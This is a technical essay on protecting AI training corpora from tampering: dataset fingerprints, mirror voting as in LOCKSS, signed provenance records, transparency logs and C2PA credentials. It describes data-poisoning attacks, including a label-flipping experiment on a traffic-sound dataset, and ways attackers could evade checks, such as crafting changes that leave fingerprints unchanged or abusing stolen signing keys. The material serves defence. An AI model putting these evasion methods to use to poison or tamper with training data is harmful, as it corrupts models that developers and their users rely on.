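A more practical problem is that the software can compare the sum with the provider's signed value only after loading the whole dataset. Developers often train a large language model on most of its text only once, so a mismatch would appear when training was nearly over. To keep bad data out of training, a team has to check each sample or shard against a separate trusted hash before using it.

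### Similarity fingerprints

Two datasets that differ by one record have entirely different root hashes, so root hashes can't show how much two datasets overlap. *Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, estimates this overlap from short fingerprints. An investigator could use it to find out whether two models were trained on the same compromised data, even if neither developer would share that data.

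Datasig hashes every record and then applies MinHash, which in effect puts the records in 400 different random orders and keeps the lowest value from each. These 400 values form the dataset's fingerprint. If the records of two datasets are put in the same random order and the first record is in both datasets, their fingerprints have the same value in that position. The share of matching positions therefore estimates the number of records the datasets have in common, divided by the number of distinct records in the two combined.

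Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The fingerprints gave a similarity of 52.5% between the full training set and half of it, compared with a true value of 50%. For the test set's share of the whole collection, they gave 13%, compared with a true value of 14.28%. The company expects an error of under 5 percentage points. A full list of record hashes would give the exact overlap, also without revealing the records directly, but for a billion records it would take up 32 gigabytes instead of a few kilobytes.

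With an error of a few points, the fingerprint is accurate enough to trace where a dataset went, but not to detect a small attack. If an attacker replaces 250 records out of a billion, the chance that any of the 400 values changes is about 1 in 5,000. Datasig is open source, so an attacker who has the dataset can also run it and choose alterations that leave the fingerprint unchanged. A matching fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

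A low score can mislead too. Datasig compares exact hashes of records, so adding a space to the end of every text would reduce the similarity to zero. Perceptual hashes, discussed later, tolerate similarly small edits to images.

### Hashes that corpora and hosts publish today

Common Crawl publishes a SHA-1 hash of the content of every page it captures. The hash does not cover the page's address or the time of capture. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* shows that the hash is in both the monthly index and the WARC record header. Both copies are in the same storage as the pages. The announcement by Paris and colleagues gives the number and total size of the crawl's files, but no hashes for the files.

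*Common Crawl document-digest bloom filter* packs 31 million document hashes, mostly from PDFs, into a 71-mebibyte file that people can use to test whether a known document was in one particular crawl. The test gives a false match for about one in 10,000 documents that were not in the crawl. It can also miss large documents, because Common Crawl cuts off long files and hashes only the part it keeps. The limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since.

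Common Crawl has planned a stronger safeguard, a blockchain that would hold hashes of its crawls so that nobody could replace the hashes unnoticed. Chainwire's *Constellation Network and Common Crawl Provide Secure Validation of AI Training Data* (2024) announced the plan in December 2024. Common Crawl (2025) wrote the following April that it expected delivery later that year. The August 2026 announcement does not mention the blockchain.

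The crawls are stored on Amazon S3, which also keeps checksums. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026) explains that uploaders can choose from ten functions, including SHA-512. If they don't supply a checksum, S3 uses CRC64NVME, which detects accidental damage well but doesn't protect against an attacker, who can easily construct a different file with the same value. When a large file is uploaded in parts, its checksum may be computed from the checksums of the parts, and a user can't reproduce it without knowing how the uploader divided the file. Digital Corpora's *SHA2-256 and SHA3-256* avoids these problems by listing two ordinary cryptographic hashes of each file's contents next to the download.

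Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing AI datasets, has SHA-256 hashes for its large files, though users don't always know this. In *File checksums*, a post on the page for the open text corpus Dolma, jwkirchenbauer asked for a list of hashes like those available for two other corpora, the Pile and RedPajama. A staff member replied that the name of each stored file was already its SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face's command-line tool can now check a downloaded dataset against the site's hashes and, like BagIt software, report missing or extra files.

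Hugging Face's newer storage system uses the XET protocol. The company's *Upload Protocol* says that XET's hashes are used both to avoid storing duplicates and to verify integrity. XET uses the BLAKE3 hash function throughout. It builds a hash tree from a file's blocks, then hashes the root once more to get the file's hash. Ordinary SHA-256 tools cannot check this hash, so dataset publishers should continue to give SHA-256 hashes as well.

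In all these cases, the organisation that stores the data also supplies the hashes, so a compromised host could serve altered files with matching hashes. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes a copy of Common Crawl's monthly crawl on Hugging Face, which lets users download the same WARC file from both hosts and compare the hashes.

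## Independent mirrors that audit one another

When copies from two hosts differ, a stored hash can show which one is right, but only if the user trusts whoever stored the hash. If that custodian makes a mistake, is hacked or acts dishonestly, altered data can pass every check. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a preservation system from Stanford University Libraries, removes this dependence on a single custodian by having libraries check their copies against one another.

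A majority vote needs at least three copies. LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four, because one copy is likely to be unavailable at any given time.

The system began with online journals. Publishers did not sign their articles or supply manifests, so libraries had no trusted baseline hashes. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, argue that the best available evidence of a correct copy was agreement among many libraries that had obtained the material independently. They avoided relying on digital signatures because a private key kept for decades will probably leak.

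### How a poll works

LOCKSS checks content in batches, such as one year of a journal. CLOCKSS, an archive that libraries and publishers govern jointly, describes the steps its computers follow:

1. One computer, the poller, picks a random sample of the others and sends each of these voters a new random number, p.
2. Each voter picks its own random number, v. For every file in the batch, it computes H(p ‖ v ‖ file), the hash of the two numbers and the file joined end to end, and sends the results to the poller.
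3. The poller does the same calculation on its own copy, using each voter's number in turn, and compares the results.
4. If the poller's file is missing or differs from the consensus, the poller downloads a replacement from a voter that agreed with the consensus, then checks the replacement against the votes.

Without the random numbers, a voter could hash each file once, save the result and send it in every later poll, even after losing or altering the file. Rosenthal pointed out this weakness in cloud storage. The poller's random number, p, changes the correct answer in each poll, so the voter needs the file itself to compute it. The voter's random number similarly prevents the poller from reusing old hashes of its own copy.

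However, the random numbers don't prove where the file is. A voter that had deleted its copy could fetch the file from another mirror when the poll began, and two supposedly separate mirrors could share one disk. A malicious voter could also keep both the original and an altered version, and choose which one to vote with.

In the 2003 design, the poller keeps or replaces its copy only after a landslide vote, and a closer result raises an alarm for staff to investigate. The reasoning is that random damage differs from copy to copy, so a damaged copy disagrees with nearly all the others. A close vote suggests that someone has made the same change to several copies.

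### Four malicious mirrors out of twelve

Suppose 12 organisations hold mirrors of a corpus, 4 of them are malicious, and an honest one polls 6 of the other 11 at random. The malicious mirrors have a majority only if the poller picks all 4 of them and 2 of the 7 other honest mirrors. There are 21 ways to choose those 2, and 462 ways to choose 6 voters from 11, so the probability is 21/462, or about 4.5%.

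If each of the 8 honest mirrors calls a poll every 100 days, together they call about 29 a year, and the attackers have about a 74% chance of a majority in at least one of them. They can vote honestly in the rest, so nobody has a reason to suspect them. If a simple majority were enough to replace a copy, the deceived mirror would then vote with the altered version too, and the risk in the next honest mirror's poll would rise to 17.5%.

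A landslide rule prevents this. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) gives 80% as an example of a landslide, which means five votes out of six. Four malicious mirrors can't reach that threshold, so the unlucky poll raises an alarm instead of replacing a good copy.

| Mirrors voting for the altered version, out of the other 11 | Chance they cast at least 4 of 6 votes | Chance they cast at least 5 of 6 votes |
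|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 17.5% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 39.2% | 6.7% |

The stricter rule makes false alarms easier to cause. Two dissenting votes out of six prevent a landslide, and with four malicious mirrors, at least two will be among the voters in about 80% of polls. Attackers could trigger so many alarms that staff stop taking alarms seriously. But every alarm also gives staff a reason to compare the copies and find out which mirrors voted for the altered one, so attackers who want to stay hidden will avoid causing alarms.

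In a network of only 12 mirrors, an honest mirror could poll all 11 others. Four attackers would then never have a majority, though the poll would need nearly twice as much hashing.

### Simulated attacks

Maniatis and colleagues tested the landslide rule in simulations of 1,000 libraries holding the same content. Each library called a poll about every three months and invited 20 others to vote. A poll needed at least 10 valid votes, and its result counted as a landslide if at most 3 votes were in the minority.

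The simulated attacker took over a share of the libraries at the start, had unlimited computing power and network addresses, and knew all the system's settings. For up to 20 simulated years, its computers voted honestly and recommended one another as voters, so they filled more and more of the honest libraries' contact lists. It then attacked for up to 10 years, or until an alarm went off. To slow this infiltration, each honest library regularly added some contacts that its staff knew from outside the system.

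The protocol kept the damage from spreading much further after the initial attack. When the attacker began with a third of the libraries, its later actions added at most 3.5% to the chance that a reader would get a damaged copy. With the strongest setting for adding known contacts, the increase was 2.7 percentage points even when the attacker began with 34% of the libraries. These figures leave out the libraries the attacker seized at the start, and a reader who chose a library at random would still have about a one in three chance of choosing one of those.

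With the same setting, an attacker that began with 34% of the libraries or fewer never corrupted more than half of all copies. An attacker that began with more succeeded in at most 12% of runs. False alarms were rare. Even if every library suffered undetected damage once every five years, far more often than in the test network, each library would see a false alarm only about once in 120 years.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, libraries run several independently written versions of the software, so one flaw does not expose them all. Maniatis and colleagues also concede that they had not shown that their simulated attack was the best possible.

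An attacker could instead try to stop the polls, so that ordinary disk errors build up without repair. Under the 2003 design, about 50 malicious computers could prevent 1,000 honest ones from checking their content. Giuli and colleagues changed the protocol to make this harder. Each computer now accepts only about one invitation a day per batch from pollers that are unfamiliar or have received more votes from it than they have given. Pollers must complete a demanding calculation to get a vote, so attackers who waste other people's computing time must use a similar amount of their own. Pollers also collect votes one by one over a long period, because finding many voters free at the same moment had proved difficult.

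They tested the new design on 100 simulated libraries over two years, with 600 batches of content each:

| Attack on all libraries | Average share of copies damaged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.052% |
| Worthless invitations, sent continuously for two years | 0.059% |
| Valid invitations, with the attacker completing every step | 0.062% |
| All communication cut off for 180 days at a time | 0.35% |

The attacker's valid invitations made each successful poll take about 2.5 times as much effort for honest libraries, but the attacker had to put in slightly more effort than they did. Cutting the network connections did the most harm, but only when the attacker kept it up for months. Limits on invitations would matter even more for a training corpus, where a single vote on a petabyte could take more than a day of reading.

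### CLOCKSS and shared faults

CLOCKSS runs the LOCKSS software on a small private network. Around 2014 it had 12 computers, five in the United States and the rest in Australia, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan and Scotland. Each held the whole archive and polled the others about each batch roughly every 100 days, so one of the 12 copies of any batch was checked about every 8 days.

But an altered copy could last much longer than 8 days. A poll repaired only the poller's copy, so a computer with altered content might keep it until its own next poll, perhaps 100 days later. A developer who downloaded a corpus from that mirror in the meantime would train on the altered data. At the time, the LOCKSS team was considering having each poll check the voters' copies as well.

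In a 59-day sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, the overwhelming majority ended in complete agreement. CLOCKSS thinks the other polls probably involved computers that were still collecting content. The sample is good evidence that the routine works in practice, but it doesn't test the system against an attacker.

The voting calculations also assume that an attacker must take over mirrors one at a time. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* acknowledges that its network has some central control, which could allow one attack to reach every copy. All 12 computers install security updates to the LOCKSS software within 24 hours, after checking each update's signature. But the person who builds and signs the software could add malicious code, and CLOCKSS saw no way to prevent that in advance.

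CLOCKSS limits other shared risks. Staff at each host institution can access only their own computer, and the central team gives up its write access to that computer once it has a good working relationship with the host. It had done this for 7 of the 11 remote computers. Some machines install operating system updates automatically while others wait for an administrator, so a faulty update would not reach them all at once. LOCKSS also advises against putting a whole network on one cloud provider.

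If one password or one software update can change all 12 copies, they offer no more protection against that attack than a single copy. Mirrors of a training corpus would need separate administrators and different storage providers. Ideally they would also use more than one program to check the data, as the simulations assumed.

### The cost of petabyte mirrors

LOCKSS's largest network, CLOCKSS, held just over 100 terabytes in about 2019. Common Crawl's *About* puts its archive at more than 10 pebibytes, roughly 100 times as much. Amazon hosts the archive in a single region, in Virginia, under a sponsorship programme. The archive keeps growing, and the October 2026 crawl added 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes before compression.

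Just making the copy could take a long time. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, described a mirror setup that copied files at about 200 megabytes per second. In March 2023, it estimated that a full copy would take about three months. At that speed, 10 pebibytes would take about 21 months, although Common Crawl's larger files should copy faster.

Polls then require mirrors to read the data over and over. If 12 mirrors each poll 6 others every 100 days, each mirror has to read its copy seven times in that period, once as the poller and on average six times as a voter. The required reading speed depends on the size of the corpus:

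| Corpus | Continuous reading speed per mirror |
|---|---|
| 50 terabytes | 40 megabytes per second |
| 1 petabyte | 810 megabytes per second |
| 10 pebibytes | 9.1 gigabytes per second |

LOCKSS warns that reading this much data may be expensive on some cloud services. Polling a random 1% of records would cut the data read by 99% and, as with sampling at a single site, would probably still detect a change that affected a few hundred records. The poller would have to keep its choice of records secret until the poll began.

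Filtered corpora are much easier to mirror than raw crawls. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a text dataset of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. It takes up about 50 terabytes, half of what CLOCKSS already held, so 12 copies would need about 600 terabytes. A group of universities could probably manage that. The software might not need much adaptation, since LOCKSS now stores content in WARC files, as Common Crawl does, and has kept the same polling protocol.

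Finding willing partners may be harder. In NDSA's 2023 storage survey, 28% of respondents took part in a cooperative storage system, down from 45% in 2019, and 63% were not considering one. Over the same period, the share using commercial cloud storage rose from 46% to 55%. If archives are losing interest in cooperative storage, AI developers may need a strong reason to adopt it. Transparency logs, discussed in the next section, are a cheaper way to catch a dishonest custodian, but hashes can't be used to restore damaged data.

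### Permission to copy

Libraries in the United States needed publishers' permission to preserve copyrighted journals. LOCKSS made that permission easier to get because each library kept only material it subscribed to and served it only to its own readers. A library also sent a replacement file only to another library that had shown, by an earlier agreeing vote, that it held the same content, so nobody could use the network to get a first copy.

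A web crawl contains pages from too many owners for a mirror to ask them all for permission. Some owners want their pages removed, but PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that Common Crawl's director has said its file format is meant to be immutable. Every additional mirror would be another place where owners could demand removal. If the publisher of a URL-list dataset can't legally share the images, mirrors can hold only the list, and their polls would check only addresses and captions.

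Running a mirror involves legal work. Software Heritage, for example, requires mirror hosts to sign a legal agreement, and its *Hosting a mirror* adds that they need a legal and operational structure for takedown requests. Software Heritage also expects hosts to stop web scrapers, especially AI bots, from copying the whole mirror. Anyone who wants to process the archive in bulk must accept its conditions of use or get special permission.

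Organisations that already hold the same corpus could avoid some of these difficulties. Votes contain hashes rather than content, so AI developers could check their copies against one another's without sending any training data. However, this would reveal which corpora they hold, which some would rather keep secret.

### Existing copies of training data

Some researchers have already copied petabytes of raw material for training. HPLT, a European academic consortium, builds its text datasets from crawls by the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) describes downloading 1,850 terabytes for the first release to national research storage in Norway and the Czech Republic. The list of crawls in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) adds up to about 4,450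 terabytes, including 12 complete Common Crawl releases. For the third version, the consortium used 7.2 petabytes, including 57 complete Common Crawl releases.

These copies show that publicly funded computing centres can handle data on this scale. But the consortium made them to process the data, and its European funding ran only from 2022 to 2025, so they may not last as mirrors. Common Crawl's own arrangements are unclear. Its undated *Overview* mentions copies on several academic cloud platforms, while its 2026 *About* page names only Amazon as the host of the main archive.

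Software Heritage has built the kind of mirror network a large training corpus would need. ENEA, an Italian research agency, launched the first full mirror in 2023, and Software Heritage later announced a second at GRNET, Greece's national research network. A third is planned in Spain under an agreement that Software Heritage (2026) announced in February. The archive held 27.8 billion unique source files at the time.

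However, the mirrors depend on one source. According to Software Heritage's *Mirror Operations*, each mirror gets its records from a central stream and its files from the central store, and its operators report its health to Software Heritage. Neither this guide nor Common Crawl's account of its hosting describes polls between mirrors. A user could compare files from several of these copies by hand, but this would lack the regular schedule, repairs and alarms of a LOCKSS-style audit.

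### When every copy has the same fault

Mirrors that copy from one host will share any fault its files already had. LOCKSS reduces this risk by having libraries download journals from the publisher separately, and CLOCKSS downloads the same content several times with different machines. If one download goes wrong, a majority vote among the copies can override it.

Having each mirror crawl the web separately would not work, because pages change between visits and servers may send different content to different visitors. Even with journals, LOCKSS has to strip out text personalised for each institution before comparing copies. Mirrors of a web corpus would therefore have to copy the same crawl, and they should do so soon after its release and compare their copies straight away. If they copied it months apart and the host changed something in between, the early and late copies would differ,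 and a vote would show only which version more mirrors had received.

Voting can't detect poisoned data in the original release, because 12 honest mirrors of a vandalised Wikipedia dump will agree in every poll.

The repair process can also restore poisoned data. Suppose staff at one mirror find a poisoned page and delete it. In the next poll, the other mirrors' votes include the page, so the first mirror's software treats it as missing and downloads it again. To remove the page permanently, the mirrors would have to agree on a new version of the corpus, as they would if the law required a deletion from every copy.

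## Signed provenance records compared with dataset documentation

If twelve mirrors hold identical copies of a corpus, that is good evidence of which bytes the publisher released, but it doesn't show who collected the data, which program filtered it, or why this year's version has fewer pages than last year's. Those facts belong in a provenance record, and a digital signature ties the record to whoever holds the signing key. Most documentation that comes with training datasets is unsigned, and much of it doesn't identify the exact data it describes.

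### Event records in archives

Archives record provenance as a series of events, such as receiving a file, converting it or checking its hash. Version 2.2 of PREMIS's *Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata* treats every stored file as a set of bits that nobody can modify. A file therefore has a creation date but no modification date. When staff convert a file, they create a new object, and an event record links it to the old one. A curator who followed this rule would never overwrite part of a corpus. Filtering a raw crawl would create a new object, and an event record would link it to the crawl.

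PREMIS's *Hierarchical Listing of Semantic Units*, which covers version 3.0, lists only an identifier, a type and a date as mandatory parts of an event. The outcome, the objects involved and the agent (the person, organisation or program that acted) are all optional. An archive could therefore write a valid record of a deduplication on 3 March without identifying the data or the agent. A training corpus needs the optional parts too, including the version of any software. According to the Library of Congress, software version only got its own field in PREMIS 3.0.

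Most archives keep these records in a database, where anyone with write access can edit them. Staff who trust the database may accept this, but a developer who downloads the corpus can't tell whether the curator wrote the record at the time or made it up later.

### From crawl to tokens

Signed records make later edits detectable. The software industry already has a format for them called in-toto. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that an in-toto statement lists the one or more files it describes, called subjects, with a hash for each, and gives the details in a predicate. The signer puts the whole statement in a signed envelope.

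Suppose Idahl and colleagues had signed a statement at each step of building their German corpus of academic web pages:

| Step | Input | Details in the statement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Live web pages, with no earlier hash | Crawler version, dates, list of sites | Root hash A (1.88 billion captures) |
| Text extraction and filtering | Root hash A | Code version, 300-character threshold | Root hash B (785.8 million texts) |
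| Deduplication | Root hash B | Code version, rule for choosing which copy to keep | Root hash C (111.3 million texts) |
| Tokenisation | Root hash C | Code version, hash of the tokenizer file | Root hash D (229.6 billion tokens) |

A developer who receives the tokens hashes them, compares the result with D, and follows the statements back to the crawl. If someone alters a text between filtering and deduplication, the input hash in the deduplication statement will differ from B. This works only if the deduplication software hashes the data it reads. If the software copies B from the previous statement instead, the chain will look intact even though the text has changed.

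Signed provenance records don't require the developer to rerun any step, which is useful when a neural network extracts the text and gives different output each time. But without rerunning a step, the developer has to trust the signer's claim that the recorded code produced the output dataset from the input dataset. Deduplication is easier to verify, because anyone with both datasets can repeat it and should get the same result.

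A statement can also be incomplete. Suppose the filter downloads a list of banned websites whenever it runs. Two runs with the same input and code could give different outputs if someone edited the list between them. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that information about what a computation depends on is often wrong. The statement should therefore include a hash of every file the step reads, including word lists and any models used in filtering.

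Manual work such as labelling needs records as well. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes LIFEDATA, a system that stores each version of a dataset with information about the labelling and who did it. A team with such records could find every label supplied by a labeller who proved malicious.

### Signatures and identities

To sign a statement, software hashes it and combines the hash with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature. Because the statement contains the corpus's root hash, one signature covers every record.

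The user also has to know who owns the signing key. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, links keys to accounts that people already have. The publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file, without having to protect a long-term key. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log identifies the signer but not the site that distributed the file. If a publisher uploads the same signed file to two sites, the signatures are identical. That hardly matters for fixity, since both sites have the same bytes. But an investigator tracing how a poisoned dataset spread would also need the sites' download records.

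Archives have to plan for much longer periods than software companies do. PREMIS warns that the services that vouch for certificates will probably not be available in the long term. It suggests that an organisation publish its public key widely, for example in a university's annual report. An archive should also store each signature together with the names of the algorithms and the certificates needed to check it.

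### Timestamps and transparency logs

A signature doesn't show when someone signed, because the signer can write any date in the statement. To get a trusted timestamp, a curator sends the hash to an independent timestamping authority. The authority signs the hash together with the current time and sends the result back without seeing the data. This shows that the data existed by then. If critics later accused the curator of cleaning up a corpus after a scandal, a timestamp from before the scandal would be a good defence.

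However, a dishonest curator could get timestamps for several versions and show each user a different one. A transparency log can expose this. Suppose a curator gives most users a corpus with root hash R but gives one company a poisoned version with root hash P, and signs both. The company's software accepts a dataset only if the curator proves that its root hash is in the log under that name and version number. The software therefore rejects the poisoned version unless the curator adds P to the log, where anyone who reads it can see two root hashes for what should be one version.

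The log's operator could help the host by showing the company a different log. To make this risky, the log is itself a hash tree, and the operator regularly signs its root hash. Users, or independent organisations called witnesses, compare the signed root hashes they have received. They can also ask for a consistency proof, a few dozen hashes at most, which shows that a newer log contains all the older entries unchanged. An operator who has shown two conflicting logs can't provide a consistency proof between them, and the root hashes the operator signed are evidence of the deception.

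Somebody still has to read the log, because if the host adds P and nobody notices the second entry for a month, the company may already have finished training. Publishers should watch for entries under their own datasets' names. This is easy to automate because a corpus with 100 versions needs only 100 entries.

### The dispute over blockchains

Some archivists have tried a blockchain, a ledger that many organisations hold and extend together, for the same purpose. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes ARCHANGEL, a trial by the UK's National Archives and three partners from 2017 to 2019. It recorded hashes of archived files, along with archivists' notes, on a blockchain that the participating institutions would maintain. The system worked, but every institution needed staff and equipment to run it. In one test, the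 size of the blockchain's blocks limited the project to 256 minutes of video. A curator who recorded only a 32-byte root hash for each corpus would avoid that limit.

ARCHANGEL's designers argued that the public trusts archives only because of their reputation, and that hashes would be a better basis for trust. David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, replied in *Web Archives As Evidence* (2018) that courts don't take archives at face value. He gives the example of Fabio Gasperini, a hacker who appealed against his conviction in the United States, where prosecutors had used copies of his web pages from the Internet Archive. The appeals court accepted the copies because the Archive's office manager had explained how it captures pages and confirmed that the copies matched, and because Gasperini's lawyers could cross-examine the manager.

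Rosenthal argues that a public blockchain could not provide a witness like this, because no identifiable people run it. For a private blockchain like ARCHANGEL's, he thinks a court would need testimony from the people who run the ledger and from the archives that supply the hashes.

Rosenthal is right that a blockchain entry can't show where data came from, since anyone can record a hash of anything. But a developer who has a trustworthy hash of a corpus from 2024 can check whether it has changed since then without a court witness. Rosenthal also thinks it would be expensive to combine the Internet Archive's hashes into hash trees, which seems less convincing because building a tree from existing hashes requires only about one short extra hash per record.

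A transparency log gives the same evidence about dates as a blockchain, and its operators can be named organisations whose staff could testify. Blockchains, including the one Common Crawl planned for its crawls, therefore seem to add little for training data.

### C2PA credentials for datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed signed provenance records, called Content Credentials, for photographs and videos. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that software collects statements about a file into a claim, which the signer then signs. Users decide whether to trust a claim based on who signed it.

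C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies signed provenance records, or credentials, to training data. If a dataset is a single file, its credential contains the file's hash. If it consists of many files, the credential can list an address and a hash for each. Dataset formats generally don't support embedded credentials, so the publisher puts the credential in a separate file. A model's credential can also include the address and hash of the dataset that its developer says it was trained on.

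C2PA also suggests credentials for the training, testing and evaluation parts of a dataset. An attacker could poison a model without altering any record, by moving records between these parts or changing the order in which the model reads them.

The file list is a plain list rather than a hash tree, so a user needs the whole list to check one image. For a very large dataset, a curator could instead list shards and publish a hash tree for the records inside them.

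A valid credential doesn't mean that the data is good. For example, a dataset of spam can have a valid credential that describes it as spam. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance is "good" or "bad", and the software checks only that the statements belong to the file, have the right form and are free from tampering.

### What libraries and archives recommended in 2026

Murray and Sternfeld wrote their report for a group of practitioners led by the Library of Congress. They observe that archives' provenance records have been of little use once copies of collections spread to other websites and social media. Those sites often removed the metadata, and the archives' hashes could not be used to check resized or converted versions. Web crawlers collect many such copies, so even if an archive had signed a photograph, the version in a training corpus might have no signature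 and a different hash.

FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a group of US federal agencies, shows how PREMIS records could be mapped to C2PA credentials. For example, a PREMIS event type becomes a C2PA action, and both have a field for the software agent. An archive could therefore reuse much of its existing information to share signed records, although FADGI describes the mapping as an illustration and is still consulting PREMIS's editors.

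The draft has four levels, which run from planning to showing that the safeguards work. One way to show this is to alter a test object deliberately and confirm that the checks detect the change. A dataset curator could easily do the same before each release by changing one label and running the usual verification.

FADGI also asks institutions to distinguish among information they have verified, statements from an identified source, and claims that nobody can verify independently. This distinction would be useful for training corpora because a user can verify the output hash of a crawl, but the crawl's date is only the curator's statement unless a trusted timestamp or other evidence supports it.

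### A signed pipeline for traffic sounds

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attack that changes labels and proposed a signed pipeline to stop it. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings of traffic at intersections in Melbourne, each labeled by vehicle type. After Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car", the trained model mistook an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so getting every truck wrong lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

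The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the dataset, but they covered about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data, which makes the result less surprising. Dahme's figure of 192 relabeled trucks in the largest test also looks wrong, because it is more than the training data contained.

In the proposed defence, each pipeline stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. The leaves of the hash tree cover the recording's identifier, its label, the audio file and the processed version that the model reads. The training software recomputes the root hash and stops before loading any data if it doesn't match. The leaves cover everything they should, but the published formula omits the length of each field, so two different records could produce the same leaf.

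Dahme uses a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could save today's signed records and forge new ones once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Entries in a widely copied transparency log would also help, since a forged record dated 2026 would be missing from old copies of the log.

The paper doesn't report what the defence costs to run. More seriously, the attacker could be the company that labels the recordings. If it changes the labels before signing them, every signature and hash will be valid. A simple table of the model's accuracy for each type of vehicle could still reveal the problem if the test labels are correct. Dahme's own comparison of defences includes this check, so the paper's conclusion that cryptographic measures are the only reliable defence is too strong.

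### What dataset documentation records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, the publisher answers a standard set of questions about why it made the dataset, how it collected and cleaned the data, and who will maintain the dataset. The answers can cover matters that a hash can't, such as whether people agreed to the use of their data. But a datasheet doesn't need to include a hash, so a reader may not know which version of the dataset it describes.

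In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, tracing where they came from and what their licences allowed. Popular hosting sites had omitted the licence for over 70% of datasets, and the error rate for licences was over 50%. Signing the sites' descriptions would not have made them correct. Finding the mistakes took independent researchers, who worked from papers and licences rather than hashes of the data.

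Croissant, a machine-readable format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files and structure. It can include a SHA-256 hash for each file, which makes it the most useful of these schemes for fixity. It can also describe a group of files by a pattern in their names, in which case the individual files may have no hashes. The format doesn't require a signature.

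An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as software. An inventory can help a developer find every model that used a compromised dataset, but it doesn't record how the data was produced. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature, so an attacker could change the hashes in them.

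The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used. For scraped data, they list the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders. It contains no hashes, so it would still be accurate if someone replaced every page from a listed domain.

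| Record | What it contains | Who vouches for it | Can an outsider check it against the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, collection, cleaning and maintenance | Dataset publisher | Only by judging whether the data fits the description |
| Data Provenance Initiative audit | Sources and licences of existing datasets | Independent researchers | Not by hash |
| Croissant file | Files, structure and often hashes | Publisher or hosting site | Yes, for files with hashes |
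| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets and software in a system | Developer, sometimes with automated tools | Only if it includes hashes and the data is available |
| EU summary | Main sources and domains | Model provider, under a legal duty | No |
| C2PA credential | Hashes and signed statements about origin | Identified signer | Yes, for the hashes |
| Signed step statements | Input and output hashes, code version | Signer of each step | Yes for the hashes; the step itself only by rerunning it |

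These records complement one another. A publisher could write a datasheet and a Croissant file, hash both, and include those hashes in the signed statement for the corpus. Readers could then tell which data the documents describe and whether the documents have changed since signing.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It recommends many of the methods that archives use, such as checking hashes when storing and moving data. It goes further by recommending quantum-resistant signatures and a signed, append-only provenance record. It also advises curators of web-scale datasets to attach a hash to all the raw data their datasets refer to.

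Under a British government code of practice from January 2025, developers who use public data should record at least its source, such as a web address, and when they obtained it. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned on certain dates, the developer can use these records to check whether the training data includes a copy from those dates, which a hash alone would not show.

FADGI's 2026 draft is more flexible. Even its highest level does not necessarily require outside verification, and archives can extend their PREMIS records instead of adopting signatures. That is reasonable for a library whose users already trust it, but a developer who downloads a corpus from a stranger has a greater need for signatures.

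None of this guidance helps much if training teams accept data without evidence. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks each dataset or model before letting it into a trusted system. The gate would use signed statements covering details such as dataset hashes, sampling rules, code versions and random seeds. It could allow an item, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. They haven't tested the gate, but they plan to measure how much it slows down work and how often it stops harmless items.

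### False statements and stolen keys

A signed provenance record can contain false statements. A data supplier might claim to have removed all medical records from a corpus without ever running the filter, and every hash would still match. Even *Sentry*, which checks signed data as it loads for training, assumes that the providers who sign the data are secure.

A buyer with access to the unfiltered data can catch some false statements by rerunning a processing step on a sample. This works when the step processes each document separately and always gives the same output for the same input. A small random sample would probably reveal widespread mistakes but miss a few isolated ones, as with sampled fixity checks.

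Attackers can also steal keys. FADGI warns that records signed with a stolen key will pass the normal checks until someone revokes the certificate. After a theft, users can still trust signatures if a log or trusted timestamp shows they were made before the theft. Without that evidence, users can't tell an old signature from one the attacker backdated. Short-lived certificates give attackers less time to use a stolen key, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can request a new certificate.

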